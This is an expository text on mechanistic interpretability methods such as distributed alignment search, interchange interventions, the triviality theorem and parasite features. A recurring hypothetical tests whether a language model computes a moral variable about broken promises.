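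Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) because researchers had been testing each new method on its own tasks with its own measures. MIB fixes the tasks, the networks and the base-source pairs, and keeps one set of test items private. Its tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out who received an object in a sentence. DAS did best at locating causal variables. The benchmark also tested sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn, without labels, to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often name these features, but they did no better than plain units, so a feature named "broken promise" may be no better a site for P than an ordinary group of units.

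Methods have improved since then, but it is hard to measure by how much. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains on the benchmark from low-dimensional and non-linear maps, though only one team entered that half of the competition. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a hidden state by its local region as well as by directions, and reports that this consistently beats other unsupervised methods and often rivals supervised ones. Muratore and Mathis still use linear maps because a successful match establishes less when the map is non-linear.

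*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to try many sites by comparing the effects of swaps. For each variable in the high-level model, the method records how swapping it changes the answer over a fixed set of pairs. For each candidate site, it records how a swap there changes the network's answer probabilities over the same pairs. On the 64 promise pairs, for instance, swapping D changes the verdict in 12 and not in the other 52, so a site for D should show that pattern. The method then matches all the variables to all the sites at once using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. The search can begin with whole layers and continue inside the most promising one, and DAS can then continue the search from there.

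On a network for the fairness task, PLOT used the original units without any rotation and scored 99.3 per cent in 4 seconds. DAS scored 99.7 per cent in 184 seconds. The 60 per cent from the brute-force search of 2023 may therefore be due as much to the search method as to how the network encodes the variable, although that search was run on a different network. It tried only neighbouring units, while PLOT can combine units from anywhere and can also amplify the change it makes.

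The benchmark's multiple-choice task is harder. Each question states a fact about an object's colour and asks for the letter of the matching option. The variables are the right option's position and its letter. Chang and colleagues looked for both in the last token's states in Gemma-2-2B, a Google network with 26 layers. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a layer's states vary most. A mask is a learned selection from a fixed list of units, directions or features.

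| Method | IIA, position | IIA, letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 510 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 25 |
| PLOT with PCA directions | 76.4% | 95.8% | 86.1% | 68 |
| Mask over PCA directions | 77.0% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 15 |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 71.3% | 79.9% | 75.6% | 15 |
| Mask over units | 78.8% | 66.1% | 72.5% | 14 |

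PLOT is most useful here as a guide for DAS, since it cuts the search time by a factor of 20 and lowers the score by only about two points. On its own, PLOT scores barely higher than a mask over PCA directions, which is faster. The position of the right option is the better analogue for D, because the network has to compute it before it can produce an answer. DAS also has its clearest lead on this variable. But the full DAS search took eight and a half hours for one token position in a small network. At that rate, ten positions in a moral story would take three and a half days.

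### A located algorithm: six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show in *Arithmetic in the Wild* how much a good search can establish. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open network from Meta, questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The network stores the months in a circle, so a natural guess was that it finds the answer by moving six places around the circle.

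Researchers ran DAS at the last token, before and after each step of each layer, for three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. Just before a block of units in layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the number worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, the success rate (IIA) for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the resulting month worked almost perfectly. The same thing happened with weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The network therefore appears to combine the two inputs in that block.

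For "six months after August", the result in the high-level model was "February", but swaps between tasks showed that the state held the number 14. DAS alone would have given the wrong impression of what the block produces. When the researchers copied the state into an unrelated addition problem, the network tended to answer 14. (Occasionally it answered 114, which they attribute to the months task never needing a hundreds digit.) Counting those answers, over 60 per cent of such swaps gave the predicted sum. Three and fifteen both correspond to March, yet they produced different numbers. Copying the state from 6 + 8 into the months task made the network answer "February". So Llama first adds in base ten and then converts the sum into a month. The researchers traced the addition to 28 units, about 0.2 per cent of the block.

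The same plan could work for the promise principle. If the network computes D, swaps of P and H should both work in one stretch of layers, and in the layers after it, swaps of D should work while separate swaps of P and H no longer do. That sequence would be much stronger evidence than one good score for D, because it would also show where D comes from. It would not settle exactly which variable the network computes, because a site that behaves like D in stories about promises might hold something broader, such as whether the agent let somebody down.

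### Directions, splits and sites

A swap may move only part of D if the site has too few directions, but with too many it also copies theft, tone or the finished verdict. When the number of directions, k, equals the size of the hidden state, the swap copies the whole state. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the common approach, which is to train separately for each k and keep the best. In the Llama study, the best k was usually the largest that the researchers tried, 8 or 16, so more directions might have done better. For D, I would report the score for every k and prefer the smallest k that scores close to the best.

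Choosing k or a layer is a form of fitting. Chang and colleagues therefore find candidate sites on one set of pairs, choose among them on a second, and score the chosen site on a third. Feucht and colleagues instead keep the subspace that scores best on the test set, which slightly inflates the reported score.

Shuffling the stories and dividing them at random isn't enough if they all come from a few templates. A direction that responds to the word "promised" would do well on both halves. A stricter split separates the stories in several ways:

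- **Topic.** Train on promises between friends and test on promises at work or in a hospital.
- **Wording.** Keep some phrasings, such as "gave her word", out of training altogether.
- **Answer format.** Train with "wrong" and "permissible" and test with "yes" and "no".

Wu and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Alpaca. A site for the lower limit, trained on prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, scored 94 per cent on that range and 95 per cent on prices between 2.51 and 5.51. The site for both limits scored 83 per cent when irrelevant text was added before the instruction, and also when the answers were changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". The same training found sites in a network with random weights that initially scored up to 69 per cent but fell to 0 on every one of these tests, which suggests that a site found by chance is unlikely to survive such changes.

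A search across many sites is likely to find some that pass by luck. If a researcher runs 320 independent searches, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 96 per cent. Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so the real figure is probably lower, but trying several values of k and several random starts raises it again. The researcher should choose the sites beforehand and publish the scores for all of them.

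A full map of scores is also evidence. In Alpaca, the two boundary models scored well at a few places and near the random baseline elsewhere. The checks appeared around layer 10, shortly after the price, and again at the final token. The two inaccurate models had middling scores at every position. As a control, Wu and colleagues also trained a site on the token just before the price, where the network couldn't yet have compared anything. In a promise story, a token before the excuse can serve as the same control. A high score for D there would mean that something in the test other than D was producing it.

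### Why a failed search proves little

If DAS finds nothing at one site, D may be somewhere else. The network might also keep copies of D at several positions, so swapping one has no effect because later layers use the others. Training can also get stuck on a poor rotation, which is why Wu and colleagues ran each search from three random starts and kept the best. They add that even their broad search couldn't prove that a structure was absent, because the network might store the variable in a highly non-linear way and researchers can test only the causal models they think of.

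A failure to find one variable is more informative if the same procedure finds another that the network must represent, such as T for the promise principle. If swaps of T work in some layers but swaps of D work nowhere, even when the researcher swaps several positions together, the stories and the software are probably fine. The failure is then evidence that the network doesn't store D in linear form, though the network could still reach the principle's verdicts through other intermediate steps.

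### When the variable is moral

A price or a month can be read from one or two words, but a moral variable may depend on facts scattered across a story, such as a promise in the first sentence, a missed train in the third, and a child who needed an ambulance in the fifth. Networks that write text from left to right compute each hidden state from the current token and the ones before it, so no state before the fifth sentence can hold the right value of D. The search should start at the last relevant fact. A researcher can also check a candidate site by reordering the story. If the excuse comes first and the breach last, a real site for D should appear after the breach, while a site tied to the excuse should move with the excuse.

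Any two stories line up at the final token of the prompt, but D is also hardest to separate from the verdict there. When Wu and colleagues changed Alpaca's answer words, scores fell most in the top layers at the last token, where the network was already preparing the word it would output. A network might settle whether a breach is excused only in those layers, just before it answers. In that case, the test needs both the pairs that distinguish D from W and a change of answer words.

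The network may also determine the value of D after the prompt has ended. Many current language models write pages of reasoning before giving a verdict, and every token they write becomes part of the input for the next. Once the network has written "she had no good excuse", later layers can take the value of D from that sentence. After that, swapping D in the states of the original story might change nothing, even if those states led the network to write the sentence.

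Asking for an immediate verdict keeps the experiment simple, but it tests a process that the network may not use when it reasons before answering. The researcher can instead make the swap at the end of the story and let the network write new reasoning from there. The wording of that reasoning will vary from run to run, so each pair needs several runs, and the score becomes the share of runs that end in the predicted verdict. To find where the network carries D within the reasoning, the researcher would have to search hundreds more tokens, in texts that no longer line up.

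## How a network can pass without using the principle

To search for the site of D, the undefeated breach, researchers train an alignment map so that swaps produce the verdicts the principle predicts. If the map is flexible enough, training can succeed even when the network has no variable that behaves like D. The swaps then produce the predicted verdicts because of how the map changes the hidden state, so the score is not evidence of how the network judges promises.

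### The triviality theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can always happen if nothing limits the map. Take any network that answers a task correctly and any high-level model that gives the same answers. Under five assumptions, some alignment map makes the network match the high-level model on every interchange intervention:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images both qualify.
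- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each high-level variable its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

These assumptions are weak, and none of them concerns how the network reaches its answers. The paper shows that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, almost surely meet the second assumption before training starts, provided their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail for a language model with a huge vocabulary, but it holds for moral verdicts if the network answers "wrong" at least once and "permissible" at least once.

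Suppose a network looks up its verdicts from remembered cases and never computes D. The proof constructs a map that re-describes the network's hidden state in new coordinates, one of which is labeled "D". Each coordinate alone identifies the entire story, which is possible because there are only countably many stories but uncountably many real numbers.

Suppose a researcher copies the "D" coordinate from a source into a base. That coordinate identifies the source story, while all the others still identify the base story. No single story produces this combination, so the ordinary runs don't constrain where the map sends it. The combination also determines the principle's prediction, "D of the source or T of the base". The map sends the combination to a hidden state that the later layers turn into that verdict. Uncountably many hidden states produce each verdict, so every combination can have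 its own state and the map stays invertible.

The map is in effect a lookup table for pairs of stories, with the principle written into it. The same construction works for every rival model that gives the same eight verdicts, including the one that goes through E and G and the one that weighs reasons with the sum S. If a perfect match under an unrestricted map showed that a network follows the promise principle, it would also show that the network follows every one of these rivals.

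### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but a researcher would still have to find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The most flexible were reversible neural networks, which can transform the hidden state in complicated ways that can be undone exactly.

The first test used a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike. Rotations had failed in its third layer, which seemed to show where the network makes the comparison. With reversible maps, the scores were nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

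The results were starker for language models. The task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times or in reverse order the second time. The networks tested came from Pythia, an open family published with snapshots from throughout training. Only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, ever learned the task, yet reversible maps reached 100 per cent IIA on randomly initialised networks of every size.

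A network that can't do the task violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so these results don't follow from the proof. They are possible because IIA measures only the network's output after a swap. The map can insert a state that makes later layers give correct answers, even if they never do so without the swap.

The 410-million-parameter network began to solve the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map scored almost perfectly at every snapshot, including those taken earlier. Linear maps (rotations, in this study) came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained network, and their scores rose roughly in step with its ability. The researchers say they can't give an argument for the intuition that this is a reason to trust linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned some of the task.

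The paper's title refers to the resulting dilemma. Networks probably store some variables non-linearly, and researchers will miss those if they use only linear maps. If they allow any map, they can find every variable in every network, and they have no theory for deciding which maps to allow between these extremes.

### Rocks, walls and networks

Philosophers had met this problem before. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system carries out a computation when its states can be mapped onto the computation's states so that the two sequences match. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose a machine passes through states A, B and A in three minutes. A rock is in a slightly different physical state in each of those minutes. If we define "A" for the rock as its state in minute one or minute three, and "B" as its state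 in minute two, then the rock also goes through A, B, A. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him had so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time.

One popular answer was to require more than a match with what actually happened. Geiger and colleagues describe David Chalmers's version, which divides the system into parts and requires the causal relations among those parts to mirror the computation. Putnam's rock fails this requirement because his definition doesn't cover what the rock would have done if it had started in another state.

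Causal abstraction was supposed to have this strength too, since it checks what happens under interventions. The triviality theorem shows that interventions aren't enough when the map is unrestricted. Such a map defines the parts of the network after the fact, much as Putnam defined the states of the rock, and it does so for every possible swap at once.

Geiger and colleagues accept such a mapping as implementation in a minimal sense, but they say an explanation should also help predict what the network does on new cases. A further experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this requirement. When they trained a reversible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, IIA was low. The map had learned how to handle particular names, which tests on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed.

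The theorem's map is extremely overfitted, so the right reply is to require that maps generalise. But a map that generalises well can still mislead.

### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the theorem's construction, because a weighted sum can't look up an arbitrary state for every pair of stories. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can produce false passes in a simpler way. They need two directions in the hidden state:

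- A discriminating direction separates the cases. States for cases with some feature lie clearly on one side, and states for all other cases lie clearly on the other.
- A steering direction controls the answer. Pushing the state far enough one way produces one answer, and pushing it far enough the other way produces the other.

A parasite feature is a learned site where a swap takes the difference between source and base along the discriminating direction and adds it along the steering direction. The swap changes the answer as predicted, even though the feature doesn't affect the answer when the network runs without intervention.

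Their thought experiment starts with an ordinary English language model. Someone adds a unit to one layer that holds −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the network behaves exactly as before. Another direction in the same layer makes the next verb singular or plural. Now consider a site at 45 degrees between the unit and that direction. Its value varies with the subject's gender, and changing that value changes the verb's number. Copying the value from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man can therefore turn "is" into "are".

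The algebra shows how much freedom a linear map has. If the site is a single coordinate, a swap changes the state to

h_new = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base))w,

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes. For a rotation, r and w are the same. For other invertible linear maps they can differ, as long as r·w = 1. In the simplest case, where the two directions are at right angles, the proof sets r to the discriminating direction and w to the discriminating direction plus λ times the steering direction. The factor λ amplifies the effect, so a small difference between cases can cause a large push on the answer.

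The theorem requires a steering direction, a discriminating direction, and enough separation between the cases for some value of λ to work. To illustrate the third condition, suppose that readings along the discriminating direction differ by at least 1.8 between the two groups of cases and by at most 0.2 within a group. Along the steering direction, the answer is settled one way above 1 and the other way below −1, and ordinary states lie between 1.5 and 2 or between −2 and −1.5. A swap between groups may have to move a state from −2 to above 1, which takes a push of more than 3, so λ must exceed 3/1.8, or about 1.7. A swap within a group must not move a state from 1.5 to below 1, so λ must be less than 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Any value between these limits gives a site that works every time.

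Networks tend to group their hidden states by many features of the input, so these conditions are probably easy to meet. A second theorem, for rotations, needs stronger conditions. A rotation can't amplify anything, so the gap between the groups has to be large compared with the range of ordinary readings along the steering direction.

### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real networks. For the gender rule they used Pythia-1B, which handles both gender and number correctly. Every sentence had a singular subject, such as "The man next to the counter". They tested a deliberately absurd high-level model in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They trained the site on 400 pairs and tested it on 50 others. The map they used is only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it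 rotates the whole hidden state and then stretches two of the new coordinates.

The swaps had strong effects across many layers, stronger than with rotations alone. In Qwen2-1.5B, another small language model, swapping at the best site multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation and the more flexible map both gave a factor of about 12 or 13. The real rule, that a verb agrees with its subject in number, gave a factor of about 74 in Pythia-1B. The absurd rule has a weaker effect than the real one, but without that comparison, a factor of 17 would look like evidence that the model uses the absurd rule.

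Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, so that parasite does no harm. The second experiment used a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, the "carry the one" step in addition. To add 27 and 64, you add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark included the carry as a plausible step in how it does so, but rotations had failed to find it. If the source is 18 + 11, where nothing carries, successfully swapping its carry value into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

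With the slightly more flexible map, the swaps succeeded, most reliably at layer 20. But three further results are evidence against the conclusion a researcher could easily have reported, that the network carries the one and that earlier work missed it by using maps that were too rigid.

The researchers changed only what the carry was supposed to do. They trained sites to use it to move the answer by each whole number from 1 to 9, and every site worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Carrying never adds 7 to a sum, so the map must have connected the carry signal to whatever direction produced the required change.

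They also removed the learned two-dimensional plane from the hidden state and let the network continue, and its accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random planes at the same layer left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average, with a spread of 0.13. The learned plane therefore matters slightly more than a random one, but far less than a carry variable should. Nearly half of all pairs of final digits produce a carry, so a network that lost track of carrying ought to get many of those sums wrong. The researchers add that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so the small drop is strong evidence rather than proof.

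Finally, they plotted how the answer changed as they moved states around the learned plane. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but moving a state along the other diagonal was what raised or lowered the answer by ten. In the same kind of plot for genuine number agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

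Together, these are good evidence that this site is parasitic, but they don't rule out a carry variable that Llama stores non-linearly or at another site.

In another experiment, the network read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive. The researchers trained a site that made the topic control the judgement, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. None of the nouns or adjectives in the test sentences had appeared in training, yet swaps at that site between sentences on different topics made the intended answer 37 times more probable relative to the other one. So a parasite can pass a test on new vocabulary, even though a map that had memorised its training data would fail it. But the nonsense rule doesn't predict the network's ordinary behaviour, because the network normally judges sentences about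 food by their adjectives.

### A parasite for the promise principle

A hypothetical network with invented numbers shows how the same mechanism could work in ethics. The network looks up its verdict from remembered cases and stores the result as a number, v. Later layers answer "wrong" when v is above 0. The hidden state also contains a number, u, which is 1 for an undefeated breach and −1 otherwise. The network might use u to predict whether an apology comes next in the story, but it doesn't use u to reach its verdict.

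The map describes the state by u and by v − u. It is linear, and adding the two new numbers together recovers v. To swap "D", a researcher copies u from the source and keeps the base's v − u, so that

v_new = v_base + u_source − u_base.

| Base case | Kinds of case | u | v | v after a source with D = 1 | v after a source with D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No undefeated breach, no theft | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 (wrong) | −1 (permissible) |
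| Undefeated breach only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | −1 (permissible) |
| Theft only | 3 | −1 | 3 | 5 (wrong) | 3 (wrong) |
| Undefeated breach and theft | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |

All 64 verdicts match the principle's prediction, "D of the source or T of the base". They include the 12 pairs where the verdict should change and the one pair that distinguished D from the idle site, the P site and the finished verdict. Yet setting u to any value while leaving v alone changes none of the network's eight verdicts.

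A rotation could do the same if u were larger. With u at 10 and −10, turning the site about 6 degrees from u towards v also gives 64 out of 64. Gradient descent would probably settle there, because this network has no better site for D.

The result depends on the thefts' value of v. Because it is 3, subtracting 2 doesn't change the verdict from "wrong". If every wrong act had a v of 1, a base with both a theft and an undefeated breach would become "permissible" whenever the source had no undefeated breach. The site would then fail on 6 of the 64 pairs.

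Checking whether a network processes two directions independently is harder for moral principles than for grammar. Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that they have no exact definition of this independence, but they offer two conditions that they think are each generally sufficient. One is that the two features are unrelated in the training data, as with a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving along the discriminating direction doesn't affect how the steering direction controls the answer. Broken promises are related to the answer "wrong" in the training data, so the promise principle can't meet the first condition. The second has to be tested with experiments inside the network.

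### The dispute over illusions

Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda had raised a closely related worry in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). As Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe it, a swap along a learned direction can create an "interpretability illusion" when that direction combines two others. The first differs between cases but has no effect on later layers. The second is dormant, meaning that it doesn't differ between cases in ordinary runs but would change the answer if its value were changed. A swap along the combined direction uses the difference in the first to change the second, and so changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues argued that such a direction misrepresents the network because it relies on a part of the state that later layers ignore.

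Wu and colleagues argued in a reply the same year that a genuine variable can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. (Geiger is an author of both papers.) Suppose a network stores a variable along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the next layer uses only the first number. When the variable increases by 1, the first number rises by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. A swap along this direction makes the same change, even though the next layer ignores the second number. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, the reply also said that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a site, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of a cause.

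Wu and colleagues seem right that relying on an ignored direction isn't enough to discredit a site. But in their example, the number that affects the answer changes in ordinary runs whenever the variable does, while a dormant direction stays constant until the researcher changes it. A researcher could therefore tell the two apart by recording the hidden states for ordinary cases.

This check would not expose a parasite, because a parasite's steering direction can be active in ordinary runs. In the promise network, v takes three different values across the eight kinds of case. When there is no theft, v even rises and falls with u, as it would if D determined the verdict.

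In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han, Tartaglini and Potts (2025) studied swaps that activate directions that stay inactive when the network runs by itself. They call a swapped state's divergence from the network's normal states harmless if it is confined to directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it takes the state outside its normal range and so activates pathways that the network doesn't ordinarily use. Activating a dormant direction is an example of the pernicious kind.

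This suggests comparing swapped states with ordinary ones and distrusting a site whose swaps produce unfamiliar states. That check would mostly miss the promise parasite. When a harmless promise receives u from an unexcused breach, its state becomes u = 1 and v = 1, the same as in an ordinary unexcused breach. The same is true, in one direction or the other, of all 12 pairs where the verdict should change. Swaps produce unfamiliar states only when the base includes a theft. Sutter, Yao and colleagues make the general point that the state may be one the network reaches naturally, "just not from these inputs". An unfamiliar state isn't proof of an illusion either, since a real swap also mixes two stories.

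### Checks and what they can exclude

**Random-network controls.** The simplest control is to repeat the whole search on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the map scores as well there, a high score on the trained network is no evidence that the network uses the principle. Reversible maps failed this control completely on the sentences about Juana and Kristi. A low score on the random network makes it unlikely that the map learned the task by itself, but it does not rule out parasites. They need a direction that steers the verdict, and training may create one. A snapshot of the network from before it learned the task is a useful second control, because by then the network has already learned a good deal about language.

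**Nonsense-rule controls.** A researcher can also train a site for a rule that the network certainly doesn't follow. In the promise test, the researcher could replace D with the day of the week, so that an act is wrong if the agent steals or made the promise on a Tuesday. This search should use the same map, number of pairs and layers as the real one. If swaps of "Tuesday" control the verdict nearly as well as swaps of D, the map is too permissive.

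The comparison is fair only if the network separates Tuesdays from other days about as clearly as it separates undefeated breaches from other cases, which a probe can check. Otherwise, the nonsense site may fail only because the direction that separates Tuesdays is weak, while a parasite for D succeeds. The carry experiment suggests a second control, which keeps the real variable D but gives it an absurd effect, such as deciding whether the network answers in English or in French. Success would show that the map can connect D to almost anything, though the connection to "wrong" could still be real.

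**Ablation** tests whether the network needs the site by removing it. The effect should be compared with that of removing random directions at the same layer, and reported separately for each kind of case. If a network loses D and treats every breach as excused, the verdict changes in only one of the eight kinds of case, so an average over all eight falls by at most 12.5 points. An average over ordinary text might not change.

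Ablation can make a real site seem unnecessary, because the network has another copy of D or compensates for the loss. It can also make a parasitic plane seem necessary, because the plane includes the steering direction. In the promise network, removing both u and v would destroy the verdicts, but removing u alone would change nothing. When the map isn't a rotation, the researcher should therefore remove the direction it reads and the direction it writes separately. If only removing the direction it writes affects the verdicts, the site is probably parasitic.

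**Plots of the learned plane.** A researcher can plot a learned site if it fits in two dimensions. The researcher moves test cases to each point in the plane, runs the rest of the network, and colours the point by the change in the output. In a parasitic plane, the line between the two groups of cases crosses the line between the regions that produce the two answers. If the plane holds a genuine variable, the cases already lie in the regions that produce their own answers.

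The plot is less clear when the network's verdicts are correct. In the promise network without thefts, moving a case from −1 to 1 along u at the same v never changes its verdict, whereas the move would matter if the network used u. The plot still looks like one for a genuine variable, because undefeated breaches lie in the "wrong" region and everything else lies in the "permissible" region. A right angle between the discriminating direction and the steering direction is only a warning sign, because the two can be unrelated without being perpendicular. A site with eight or sixteen directions can't be plotted this way.

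A stricter map leaves less room for false passes. A rotation can't amplify a weak signal, and using fewer directions gives training fewer signals to combine. Still, rotations found the gender rule in GPT-2 Medium. A stricter map is also more likely to miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues compare this with an unresolved argument about how complex a probe should be. They advise choosing linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case. For the promise principle, a researcher could report scores for a rotation, a rotation with a stretch, and a reversible map, on both the trained network and one with random weights. Readers could then see how flexible the map had to be before D appeared, and whether D appeared just as easily in the random network.

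## Ruling out rival principles and finding the limits of the rule

If a site for D, the undefeated breach, scores well on the pairs that matter, scores badly in a network with random weights, and shows no sign of being a parasite feature, the researcher has found something in the network that behaves like D. But other variables may behave like D on the same pairs, and some of them belong to principles that give different verdicts on untested stories.

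### Several explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts how many explanations can pass at the same time, using networks small enough for a computer to check a very large share of the possibilities. The first task was "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In the fairness example, XOR is true when Ann's and Ben's needs differ.

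One of these networks had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers listed 56 logical formulas that compute XOR, then searched for units that could carry each formula's intermediate steps with an IIA of 100 per cent. Four formulas passed, with 12 different assignments of steps to units in total.

The four formulas are closely related. One amounts to "at least one of them is in need, and not both", and another to "it is false that both are in need or neither is". These two use the same pair of units and differ only in which state of a unit counts as "yes", so a unit that means "at least one" in the first formula means "neither" in the second. The other two formulas add a redundant check that at least one input is true. The ambiguity about location is harder to dismiss, because two units in the first layer can carry "at least one", and swapping either of them alone gives the predicted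 output.

In another network of the same size, the researchers tried only two formulas and found 159 assignments that fitted perfectly. The median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to about 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one. That number fell as networks had to learn more logical functions at once, up to about four. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks, but nobody can count every assignment in a network that large.

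The paper also discusses whether it matters if an explanation is unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. For a moral principle, I think the answer depends on the rival. The causal model that uses E and G instead of D gives the same verdict in every kind of case, so someone who only wants to predict the network's next verdict can use either. A rival that gives a different verdict on the next story is a bigger problem.

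### A proxy for the broken promise

Let R be "someone would resent what the agent did about the promise". Suppose a network computes R instead of D, and answers "wrong" when R or T is 1. People tend to resent unexcused breaches and forgive excused ones, so R and D usually agree. Suppose also that R and D differ in 5 per cent of the source stories, and that half the base stories involve no theft.

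After a swap, the stated principle predicts "D of the source or T of the base", while the network's verdict is "R of the source or T of the base". These differ only when R and D differ in the source and the base has no theft. If bases and sources are paired at random, they differ in 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 of the pairs. The stated principle therefore has an IIA of 97.5 per cent even though the network doesn't compute D.

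A researcher could easily attribute the missing 2.5 points to the labels. If the eight kinds of case are equally common, and the labellers and the network disagree about one excuse in ten, a site that really represents D also scores 97.5 per cent.

Dropping the stories that the network misjudges makes the proxy even harder to detect, because it removes the theft-free stories in which R and D differ, which would reveal it. The mismatches that remain all involve a theft, so the verdict is "wrong" whichever variable the network uses. If mismatches are equally common with and without theft, the score rises to about 98.8 per cent.

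To separate the two variables, the researcher needs stories in which they disagree:

- D is 1 and R is 0. An agent promised her late uncle that she would scatter his ashes at a distant lake, and leaves them at the nearest one to save petrol. Nobody else knew about the promise or would care.
- D is 0 and R is 1. An agent misses his friend's wedding, where he had promised to speak, because he is driving a bleeding stranger to hospital. The friend never forgives him.

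Each of these can be the source for two theft-free bases, one with both variables set to 0 and one with both set to 1.

| Base | Source | Verdict if the site carries D | Verdict if it carries R | Verdict if it is idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise kept, nobody minds | The ashes | wrong | permissible | permissible |
| Promise kept, nobody minds | The wedding | permissible | wrong | permissible |
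| Unexcused breach, friend resents it | The ashes | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| Unexcused breach, friend resents it | The wedding | permissible | wrong | wrong |

The stated principle correctly predicts the verdicts for all four pairs if the site carries D, for two if the site has no effect on the verdict, and for none if it carries R. Adding a theft to some of the source inputs would also reveal whether the site carries the finished verdict.

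The researcher should report the score on these pairs separately. Only one pair in 40 in the random sample distinguishes D from R, so an average over the whole sample would hide the result. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 informative pairs are enough to estimate the score to within 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. A random sample would need about 7,400 pairs to include that many, so it takes much less work to write stories that separate D from R.

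The stories need variety, because a network might treat the story about the ashes differently just because somebody has died. In other versions, the person who received the promise could have forgotten it or be unusually easygoing. If R and D agree in all the training pairs for the site, gradient descent won't favor a direction that carries D over one that carries R. The researcher can put some stories where R and D disagree into training, keep others for the test, and train a second site on R's predictions for comparison.

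The researcher can also test R without swaps, which takes even less work. If the network calls the missed wedding "permissible" and the abandoned ashes "wrong", R isn't producing those verdicts. The researcher should run this check first and use swaps only for rivals that agree with the principle on every story.

The site might represent something other than resentment, such as whether someone gets hurt, whether the agent is being selfish, or more generally whether something in the story is bad. Each rival needs its own test stories, in which it and resentment differ, and ruling out one rival is not evidence against the others.

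### A rule that holds for some stories

A middling score on the separating pairs could mean that the network uses the principle in some stories and something else in the others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found a simple case of this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then ran DAS at each layer. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it held only their total. In the layers between, swaps at the sites for the partial sums gave the predicted result in some cases but not others, which suggests that the network had got further with some additions than with others.

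Pîslar and colleagues point out that a score of 70 per cent in such a case could mean either that the causal model is mostly right or that it is a misleading account of the whole process. They propose a combined causal model, which divides the possible inputs into groups and gives each group its own causal model. One of the available models is trivial, meaning that it makes no claim about intermediate steps and so can't fail. The combined model's coverage (which they call strength) is the share of inputs that get a non-trivial model, and its accuracy is IIA.

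The groups come from a search:

1. The researcher chooses a minimum IIA, such as 95 per cent.
2. For each causal model, the software scores every two inputs by how many of the two swaps between them match the prediction: neither, one or both.
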